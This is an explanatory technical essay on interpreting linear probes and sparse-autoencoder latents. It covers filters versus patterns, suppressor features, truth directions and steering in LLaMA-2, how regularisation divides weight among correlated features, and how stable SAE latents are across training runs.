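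An analyst can compute a pattern for one probe without matrix algebra. Each entry is the slope from a simple regression of one feature on the probe's log-odds score, so the analyst only needs to score every input and calculate each feature's covariance with the score. The probe's intercept does not affect the result.

For LDA and for least-squares regression on a yes-or-no label, the pattern is proportional to the difference in means, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. An analyst can therefore learn as much about the location of the signal by looking at one feature at a time as by fitting the model. Logistic regression uses a different loss, so the match is not exact in general, but it can be very close. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that, across 150 language-model probes, the median cosine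 similarity was 0.99 between the pattern and the difference in means, and 0.30 or less between the pattern and the weights.

### A simulation with a known answer

Haufe and colleagues simulated data from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid so that they could compare filters and patterns with a known truth. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so the two overlapped in the upper left. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60%, and random noise that was correlated between channels 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, with a new noise covariance matrix for each dataset.

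They fitted three logistic regressions to each dataset. One had no penalty, one penalised the sum of the absolute weights (L1) and one used the ridge penalty on squared weights (L2). They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation, then correlated each weight vector with the true signal pattern.

| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
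| Logistic regression weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from the three regressions | 0.96–0.99 |

The paper's text attributes the figure of 0.44 to ordinary least squares (OLS), but its methods and chart both show an unpenalised logistic regression. Each channel's covariance with the label, which requires no classifier, did as well as the patterns. Each channel's correlation with the label did worse because it divides by the channel's total variation. In the upper left corner, the distractor inflated that variation and made a strong signal look weak.

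All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Those weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that they would have been statistically significant. This problem is different from the sampling instability that collinearity causes, which repeated fits would expose.

The size of the gap between filters and patterns depends heavily on the simulation's design. The distractor was six times as strong as the signal and overlapped with it, and the data followed the linear model that the pattern formula assumes. The simulation therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but its figure of 0.44 can't be used to estimate how badly a typical probe's weights would perform.

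Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, provided a further check because the physics of how current spreads through the head predicts the voltages a single source in the brain should produce. The researchers extracted five rhythmic signals from 59 electrodes on a resting volunteer. A single source reproduced each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but reproduced the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. No comparable physical law exists for checking the patterns of a language model.

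### Where patterns mislead

A pattern has a non-zero entry for every feature correlated with the extracted signal, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the past-tense sentences in a dataset come from novels and the present-tense ones from headlines, the past-tense sentences will be longer, so a neuron that records only length will appear in the pattern for tense. Haufe and colleagues accept this because such a feature is statistically related to the signal. They add that no analysis of the data can show whether two brain processes occur together naturally or only because of how the experiment was designed. For a language model, an analyst can sometimes find out whether a correlation comes only from the dataset by building a new one in which tense and length are unrelated.

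The pattern also describes the signal the probe extracted, which may not be the one the analyst wanted. Suppose a poor fit to the Gaussian example ignored x₂ and used the filter (1, 0). Its score would still contain the noise that x₁ shares with x₂, and the formula would return the pattern (1, −0.09). The second entry looks small because x₂ varies so little, but the correlation between x₂ and the score is −0.43. The difference in means, which uses the true labels instead of the score, still gives x₂ exactly zero. The paper recommends checking the accuracy of the extracted signal before interpreting its pattern. Labels are available for any probe, so computing the difference in means as well takes little extra computation.

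A feature's scale also affects its pattern entry, because patterns are based on covariances. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.05 with the score, and another has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first has the larger pattern entry, 2.5 compared with 0.9 in the same units. Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in EEG, when a large artefact is slightly correlated with the task, and suggest also looking at correlations in such cases. However, their simulation shows that correlations understate a signal wherever the noise is strong.

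The formula covers only linear relationships. A feature that matters in combination with another feature can have a pattern entry of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear models. Wilming and colleagues caution that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, which makes it unclear how much importance they should receive.

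### How often do signal-free features rank highly?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the examples of Haufe and colleagues are special cases with a weak signal and a lot of noise. For realistic noise, they used a recording with 38 usable channels from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient at rest. They divided the recording into 116 trials, assigned the trials to two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition. They varied the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the noise, and the number of channels containing it from 2 to 38.

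The researchers then trained two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and a method that groups the weights by channel. Channels without any signal ranked highly mainly when the signal was weak, and in most settings such a channel was unlikely to be among the top ten. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives when the signal was more than four times as strong as the noise. They conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the true differences between conditions, but that it is hard to know in advance whether they will for a given problem.

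This is good evidence that large weights on signal-free features are not inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are rare. When 36 of the 38 channels carried signal, for example, at most two could be false positives. The study also didn't vary how strongly the noise was correlated between channels, which determines a suppressor's weight. In the formula from Wilming and colleagues, the ratio of the two weights doesn't depend on the strength of the signal, so a stronger signal would not remove a suppressor from the optimal classifier. The study's classifiers had about 38,000 features, one for each channel and time point, and only 116 trials. Their penalties on large weights probably limited how much noise they could cancel.

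An analyst can look for suppressors in a fitted probe by comparing each feature's coefficient with the difference in the feature's mean between the two labels. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains what each combination implies in an experiment where the researcher controls the stimulus. A feature that helps predict the stimulus but does not vary with it provides context about the state of the brain and is not an effect of the stimulus. A feature that varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to the prediction is at most an indirect effect. In the tense example, the length neuron belongs to the first group because it has a large coefficient but the same average for past and present tense.

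## Does a probe's weight vector show how a language model represents a concept?

Interpretability researchers often assume that a language model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If truth is represented this way, the activations for true statements differ from those for false ones by roughly the same vector, whatever the statements are about. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a truth direction might exist. In the paper's training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements. A one-layer model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed.

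A probe's weight vector has one coefficient for each activation coordinate. It is a filter for predicting the concept from the activations, which is different from the pattern, the direction in which the concept shifts them. In measurements on two language models, the angle between the filter and the pattern was typically more than 70 degrees.

### Truth and formality

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains the gap with hypothetical data in which truth shifts the activations along one direction and an unrelated feature makes them vary along another, non-perpendicular direction. They suggest that such overlap may be typical, because a model may represent more features than it has coordinates, in which case the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

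Suppose the unrelated feature is how formal the text is, and the activations have two coordinates. The activations average (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones, so truth lies along the first axis. Formality varies with a standard deviation of 3 along the diagonal, raising or lowering both coordinates together. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Within each class, the covariance matrix Σ then has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), and its inverse has rows (0.55, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.55).

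The difference in means is (4, 0), which lies exactly along the truth direction because formality has the same average in both classes. If the activations are normally distributed, the true logistic coefficients are Σ⁻¹ times that difference, or (2.2, −1.8), which is 39 degrees from the truth direction. The negative coefficient on the second coordinate cancels most of the effect of formality on the first.

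The size of the tilt depends on how much the directions overlap and how much formality varies. If t and f are vectors of length 1 along truth and formality, v is the variance of formality and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise, the coefficients are proportional to

t − [ v / (v + σ²) ] (t·f) f

If the directions are perpendicular, t·f is zero and there is no tilt. As v grows, the coefficients approach a direction perpendicular to formality, which is 45 degrees from truth in this example.

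A different argument is needed when the classes are perfectly separable, because an unpenalised fit then has no finite solution. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction of the weight vector instead approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In their illustration, this direction also tilts away from the truth direction.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

With equal numbers of true and false statements, a probe that uses the tilted coefficients classifies 93% correctly, compared with 80% for one that uses the difference in means as its weights. The tilted coefficients are therefore normally the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether a concept is present.

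That advantage depends on the noise staying the same. If every statement in a new dataset were equally formal, there would be no variation in formality to cancel, and the difference in means would classify 98% of statements correctly, compared with 94% for the logistic coefficients. Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of their mass-mean probe. They multiply the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ for test data from the same source as the training data, and use the difference unmodified for other datasets.

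Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. In the example, adding (4, 0) turns the average false statement into the average true one without changing formality. A researcher who steers along the logistic probe's coefficients instead has to add about (2.4, −2.0) to change the probe's score by the same amount. This moves the activations 4.4 units along truth and 2.8 units, almost a standard deviation, towards informality. The steered activations would look more like those for true statements, but also more like those for casual text.

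Marks and Tegmark compared both kinds of direction in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained probes on simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They then shifted the model's activations while it judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each shift was large enough to move the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. An effect of 0 in the table means the model's answers didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, or the reverse.

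| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

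The difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across four sets of true and false training statements, although both kinds of probe had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. Its advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The logistic shift's weaker effect could be due partly to its length and not just its direction. The researchers scaled it to change the probe's score by as much as the difference in means does. Moving along a probe's coefficients is the shortest way to change its score by a given amount, so the logistic shift's length equals that of the difference in means multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In the formality example, the lengths are 3.1 and 4. If the cosine in LLaMA-2 were 0.3, the logistic shift would be less than a third as long as the difference in means. Using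 shifts of equal length would have separated the effects of length and direction.

### The gap in 150 language-model probes

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured the angle between coefficients and patterns. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The researchers copied activations from the chain, one token at a time, into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. The label was whether that run gave the correct answer.

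They fitted a separate probe for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two models, using standardised activations and a ridge penalty. On questions left out of training, the probes at the main layer studied in each model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then converted the coefficients back to the original units and compared their directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

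| Median cosine between | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Coefficients and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Coefficients from the least similar training folds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns from the least similar training folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, and 0.23 to 77 degrees. Both cosines are still far larger than those between random directions in LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional activation space, which are typically about 0.016 in absolute value. The cosine between a probe's coefficients w and its pattern is also always positive, because it has the same sign as wᵀΣₓw, the variance of the probe's score.

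The fold comparison probably understates how much the coefficients depend on the sample. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions share three-quarters of their training questions. Suppose estimation errors average out as they do for a sample mean. If e is the squared length of the error relative to that of the true vector, two versions that share a proportion q of their data have a cosine of about

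(1 + qe) / (1 + e)

With q = 0.75, a cosine of 0.82 implies that e is about 2.6. Setting q to zero gives a cosine of 0.28 for two probes with no training questions in common. The same calculation gives 0.96 for the patterns. These estimates are rough and somewhat pessimistic because they use the least similar pair of folds, but they suggest that sampling error explains a good part of the difference between coefficients and pattern. Noise cancellation is therefore not the only possible cause of the low cosines.

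A stable pattern doesn't guarantee successful steering either. For each question, the researchers computed a steering direction by taking the average activation of the successes and subtracting half the average of the failures. Steering each question with its own direction raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%, although computing these directions required knowing the correct answers. Steering with the average of these directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

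### Coefficients depend on the units and the basis

The cosine can also be low when features are uncorrelated but have different scales. For example, two uncorrelated coordinates might have standard deviations of 1 and 10, with the classes differing by one standard deviation on each. The difference in means is then (1, 10) and the logistic coefficients are (1, 0.1), so their cosine is 0.20. Standardising the coordinates makes both vectors (1, 1), and the cosine becomes 1. The comparison of 150 probes used the original units, so its cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 reflect unequal scales as well as any correlation.

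The underlying reason is that coefficients and activations respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates. If a researcher replaces every activation x by Mx, where M is an invertible matrix, the difference in means d and the coefficients w of an unpenalised fit become

d′ = Md and w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

The predictions stay the same when the coordinates change, because w′ᵀx′ = wᵀx. The difference in means changes just as an activation does, so adding it to the activations has the same effect in any coordinates, but the effect of adding the coefficients depends on the units in which the researcher fitted the probe. In an appendix, Marks and Tegmark describe the extreme case of whitening, a transformation after which the coordinates within each class are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the logistic coefficients then point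 exactly along the difference in means.

Even a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, can change which coordinate looks important. In the example with truth and formality, the coefficients are 2.2 and −1.8, so the two coordinates seem to matter about equally. If we instead describe the same activations by (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the coefficients become 0.28 and 2.83, and the second coordinate seems ten times as important as the first. The predictions stay the same, and so does the 39-degree angle between the weight vector and the difference in means.

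A ranking of coordinates is informative about the network only if the network gives those coordinates a special role. Neurons may have such a role, because a neural network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. A language model usually applies no such function to the vector it passes from one layer to the next. Apart from some details of normalisation, someone could rotate that vector and adjust the surrounding weight matrices without changing the model's output, so each of its coordinates may be just an arbitrary axis. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reviews conflicting evidence on neurons. Some studies found that individual neurons often match human concepts, while another found them no easier to interpret than random directions.

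### Images with a known concept direction

Image networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can add a concept to a picture and measure how the activations change. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to study concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations meant to represent human concepts. Researchers usually take these directions from the weights of a linear classifier. The paper proposes using the pattern instead, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

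The team inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of birds in which one body part defined each class. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to the measured change in activations than the classifier's weights were. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it, as theory predicts.

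Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to correct networks that had learned to rely on the inserted artefacts. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the artefact's direction. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence located on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when the penalty used the pattern, but only to 54–60% when it used the weights of four kinds of linear classifier.

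Results were mixed for other networks. When every test image contained a timestamp, the pattern raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best classifier weights. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the classifier weights kept it at 82% or above. On the brightened X-rays, ResNet18 reached 74% accuracy with logistic regression weights, compared with 67% with the pattern.

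An inaccurate direction can also lead to a false conclusion about what a network uses. In a two-dimensional simulation, the researchers built a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept along (1, 1). Moving along the concept doesn't change the classifier's output, because the dot product of the two vectors is zero. The pattern correctly showed no effect, but the weights of a probe for the concept showed one whose size depended on the direction of unrelated noise.

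These experiments favour the difference in means in one respect. If someone adds a concept to randomly chosen images, nothing else differs systematically between the images with and without it, so the difference in means estimates the average change in activations caused by adding the concept. In natural datasets, other things usually differ too.

### When the classes differ in something else

Suppose the true statements in the earlier example are also 3 units more formal on average. The difference in means becomes (6.1, 2.1), which is 19 degrees from the truth direction because it includes the whole difference in formality. The logistic coefficients change much less, from (2.2, −1.8) to (2.4, −1.6), because formality varies so much within each class that the regression gives little weight to the gap between classes. The difference in means is still closer to the truth direction here, but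 its error grows with the gap in formality.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far probes depend on such accompanying features in ResNet50, an image network. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe without any images of the object. For horses, for example, it learned to tell horse-free images that the first probe had mistaken for horses from ordinary horse-free images. The second probes still identified the original objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes for the same object was 0.62.

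This kind of accuracy is weak evidence that a probe's direction represents its named concept. The cosine between the two probes is harder to interpret because the researchers selected the mistaken images using the original probe's score, and that selection alone would make the probes somewhat similar.

They also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with unrelated scenes. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the classifier and from 80% to 54% for the difference in means (guessing would give 50%). Probes trained to match the outlines of the objects fell from 63% to 59%. Since even these did poorly, the artificial backgrounds may have made the objects harder for the network itself to recognise. But the difference in means was no more robust than the classifier, and unlike the classifier's, its accuracy did not improve with more training images. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass,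 the one exception hardly changes the average, but training can adjust a classifier's weights to account for it.

With only 10 training images, the classifier's weights and the difference in means were almost the same vector, but with 50 they had diverged. A small gap between the two in one study is therefore not evidence that the gap would stay small with more data.

A more carefully designed dataset can remove some accompanying features. In the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to the text. In the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because a model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the statement false. If two datasets are the same size and each has equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference in means for the combined data is the average of the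 two separate differences. An accompanying feature that shifts the activations by equal amounts in opposite directions in the two datasets then cancels, while a shared truth direction remains.

Adding the negations increased the effect of the difference in means in all four of Marks and Tegmark's city comparisons. The same approach failed for statements about numbers. Combining "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements reduced the effect on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain the drop.

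They also derived a difference-in-means direction from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, instead of from true and false statements. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet adding it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations had an effect of 0.70 on false Spanish statements, close to the 0.77 for the direction derived from city statements. Probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test could not show whether either direction changed the model's answers through its representation of truth or of plausibility.

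## Do penalties or sparse features make the coefficients readable?

When a probe's coefficients are hard to interpret, analysts commonly penalise large coefficients or fit the probe to SAE latents instead of raw activation coordinates. Penalties make the coefficients more stable, and latents make them easier to read because latents usually come with short text descriptions. But correlated features remain correlated, and the analyst's choice of penalty or SAE affects which of them get the weight.

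### How a penalty divides the weight

When two neurons have identical activations, only a penalty can distinguish between pairs of coefficients with the same sum, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). Ridge regression's L2 penalty (the sum of squares) is 2, 4 and 10 for these pairs, so a ridge fit divides the weight equally. The lasso's L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) is 2, 2 and 4, so every split without a negative coefficient is equally good, and the software's algorithm determines which one the analyst sees.

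Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed using both penalties together:

loss + λ Σ |βⱼ| + (α/2) Σ βⱼ²

They prove that identical features get identical coefficients if α is above zero. If the two coefficients differed, replacing both with their average would leave the predictions unchanged and lower the penalty. Their proof is for squared error, but the same argument works for the log loss.

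Features that are nearly identical show the same tendencies. In an earlier least-squares example, two standardised features had a correlation of 0.99 with each other and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the target. Adding penalties to half the mean squared error gives:

| Penalty | β₁ | β₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | −0.75 | 26% |
| L1 (λ = 0.05) | 0.45 | 0 | 25% |
| Elastic net (λ = 0.05, α = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 24% |
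| L2 (α = 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 24% |
| L2 (α = 1) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 21% |

Depending on the row, feature 2 has a negative effect, no effect, or almost the same effect as feature 1. If the correlations with the target were 0.48 and 0.50 instead, the L1 coefficients would be (0, 0.45). In a sample of 100 inputs, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Zou and Hastie also show that if two elastic-net coefficients have the same sign, the difference between them, relative to the overall size of the target, is at most √(2(1 − ρ)) divided by the strength of the squared penalty, where ρ is the correlation between the features. The square root is 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14 at 0.99. This limit doesn't depend on how either feature is related to the target, so two highly correlated latents can get similar coefficients even if the network uses only one of them.

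The elastic net is still useful for finding groups of correlated features. Zou and Hastie simulated an outcome that depended on one hidden quantity and, a tenth as strongly, on another. They regressed it on three noisy copies of each quantity. As the penalty varied, the L1 coefficients moved erratically, while the elastic net kept the three copies of the important quantity together. An analyst could see from this which group mattered, but there was no correct way to divide the weight within the group, because the outcome depended on the hidden quantity, not on the copies.

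The choice of penalty can also change which features the regression keeps. In data on eight clinical measures from 67 prostate cancer patients, the lasso and the elastic net each kept five measures, but only four were the same. The highest correlation between any two measures was 0.76.

### When L1 finds the right features

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when an L1 fit will identify the relevant features, meaning those with non-zero coefficients in a true linear model, if it has enough data. They call their answer the irrepresentable condition. To check it for one irrelevant feature, we regress that feature on all the relevant ones, reverse the sign of any slope whose feature has a negative true coefficient, and add up the slopes. The total must be strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature:

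| C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁) | < 1

Here C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant features, C₂₁ contains those between irrelevant and relevant features, and β₁ contains the true coefficients of the relevant features.

Zhao and Yu give an example with three features and 1,000 observations. The target is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, and the third feature is irrelevant:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where x₁, x₂ and e are independent and have a variance of 1. The slopes add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. As the penalty weakened from its maximum, x₃ was the first feature to enter the model, and it never left. We can see why by comparing penalties. Adding x₁ + x₂ to the prediction directly requires two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. A coefficient of 1.5 on x₃ adds the same x₁ + x₂, plus a little noise, for a penalty of only 1.5.

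When the target is −2x₁ + 3x₂, the slopes cancel and a suitable penalty excludes x₃. The features and their correlations are the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows only the correlations can't tell whether the L1 penalty will select the right features.

A single correlated pair doesn't break the condition. If only one feature is relevant, or if there are only two features, the condition holds for any correlation below 1, although a correlation of 0.99 may require a lot of data. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant features grows. Zhao and Yu show that it holds with q relevant features if every correlation is smaller in size than 1/(2q − 1), which is 0.11 for five relevant features and 0.01 for fifty. They also generated random correlation matrices, and the condition held in 83% of cases with 32 features, 4 of them relevant, but in only 20% with 256 features,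 32 of them relevant. With 64 relevant features out of 256, it held in none of 1,000 cases.

Activations don't have random correlations, so these percentages don't carry over to a language model. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes a small set of truly relevant features. The tense of a sentence doesn't come from a network's activations, so a probe for tense may have no true set to recover. A behaviour regression at the last layer does have true coefficients, but typically few of them are zero.

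### A good penalty for prediction keeps too many features

Analysts usually choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit. A penalty chosen this way is often too weak to single out the relevant features, even when no features are correlated.

In a least-squares fit with 1,000 uncorrelated latents, of which ten have large effects and 990 have none, an L1 penalty shrinks every estimate towards zero by the same amount and sets smaller estimates to zero. The best predictions come from shrinking by about two standard errors. By chance, about 5% of the irrelevant latents have estimates larger than that, so roughly 60 latents keep nonzero coefficients, 50 of which are irrelevant. Shrinking by 3.3 standard errors would remove almost all of those 50, but it would also shrink the ten real effects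 further and roughly double the squared error of the coefficients.

Correlation between features makes the conflict worse. Zhao and Yu explain that the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients of relevant features too much, and that irrelevant features correlated with them then enter the model to compensate. In the glass study by Sharma and colleagues, predictive accuracy was no better a guide to how strong the L2 penalty should be.

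### Perfectly separable classes

A probe on 4,096 activation coordinates from 3,000 prompts can perfectly separate almost any labelling of those prompts, including a random one. With about 8,200 prompts, twice the number of coefficients, it can still separate half of all possible labellings. When the probe separates the labels perfectly, the size of the coefficients depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

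In the simplest case, a single feature equals 1 for every "yes" input and −1 for every "no" input. The average log loss is 0.31 for a coefficient of 1, 0.007 for 5 and 0.00005 for 10, and it keeps falling as the coefficient grows. An L2 penalty stops the growth at 1.6 for α = 0.1, 3.4 for α = 0.01 and 5.2 for α = 0.001. By default, scikit-learn's logistic regression uses a penalty equivalent to α = 1/n when the loss is averaged over n inputs. The coefficient would therefore rise from 3.4 with 100 inputs to 5.2 with 1,000, although the relationship between feature and label is the same. Without a penalty, gradient descent would reach about 6.9 after 1,000 steps of size 1 and 13.8 after a million.

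When training stops can also change how the coefficients rank. Suppose two "yes" inputs have activations (2, −1) and (2, 6), and two "no" inputs have activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −6). Starting from zero, gradient descent first moves along the difference in means, (4, 5), so the second coordinate has the larger coefficient. As training continues, the inputs closest to the boundary account for a growing share of the loss, and the coefficients slowly turn towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that direction is (1, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight.

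Both directions classify all four inputs correctly. A strong L2 penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early, and a very weak one gives nearly the maximum-margin direction. Two researchers with the same activations and 100% training accuracy could therefore report different coordinates as the most important, only because their software used different defaults.

### Do SAE latents make better probes?

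A sparse probe uses only a small number, k, of the available features. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing in 2023 to look for informative neurons, and researchers later applied it to SAE latents. If each latent corresponds to a concept the network represents, a probe on latents should be able to predict many labels using only a few latents for each, and it should need fewer examples than a probe on raw activations.

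Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with labels such as whether a headline made the front page or which sport an athlete plays. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded its activations at the last token in layer 20. Their SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the classes. They compared these with methods that used the raw activations, including L2-penalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

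The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" input above a randomly chosen "no" input. In most tests, they simulated an analyst who picks the method with the best validation result for each dataset, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the analyst's test results. In the tests with label noise or changed test prompts, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

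| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" labels | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed test prompts | Translations and other alterations, 8 datasets | Worse than logistic regression |

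The simulated analyst chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets under standard conditions, so the latents were sometimes competitive. The study measured prediction rather than readability, but it removes one argument for trusting the coefficients, that latents must be the right units because they predict better. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even perfect features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probes.

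Readable latents did help the researchers notice problems in the data. One latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. They then found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have found the same flaw without an SAE, because the ordinary logistic probe also scored punctuation highest when they applied it to 2.8 million tokens of other text.

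Selecting latents by their difference in means also helps interpretation because it excludes any latent with the same average in both classes, including pure suppressors. But the selected latents can still be correlated with each other, so their coefficients have the same problems as any others.

### Splitting, absorption and wrong labels

A latent can have a readable label and still not cover exactly the concept the label names. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two known problems. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent is active instead. For example, a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" if the SAE also has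 a latent for "lion".

A wider SAE can lower a concept's rank among standardised coefficients by splitting the concept across several latents. Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs and a single latent equals 1 whenever it is present. That latent has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a coefficient of 4 per unit becomes 2.0 per standard deviation. If a wider SAE divides the concept equally among ten such latents, each is active on 5% of inputs and has a standard deviation of 0.22. The coefficient per unit can still be 4 for each latent, but the standardised coefficient falls to 0.87.

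Because of absorption, a probe for words that start with L has to include the lion latent to classify "lion" correctly, and that latent may need as large a coefficient per unit as the general starts-with-L latent. If "lion" is rare, an L1 penalty will probably set the lion latent's coefficient to zero, which would barely reduce average accuracy. The latent's absence from the final list would then reflect how often the word appeared in the dataset.

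Researchers typically use another language model to write the text descriptions of latents, and the descriptions can be wrong. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description mentioned only the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. A reader who relied on either description would misinterpret the latent's coefficient.

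### Would another SAE have the same latents?

An SAE's latents depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,000 latents each from different starting weights, using the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the vectors the two latents use to read activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the vectors they use to write them. Only 42% of latents were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so a good description is not evidence that a latent would appear in another training run.

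In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found more agreement. They compared only the vectors that latents use to write activations, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The higher agreement may partly reflect the smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get larger. The threshold in both studies is fairly loose, because it allows matching vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart.

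The unstable latents mattered less individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but the effect on GPT-2's predictions was still much smaller. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

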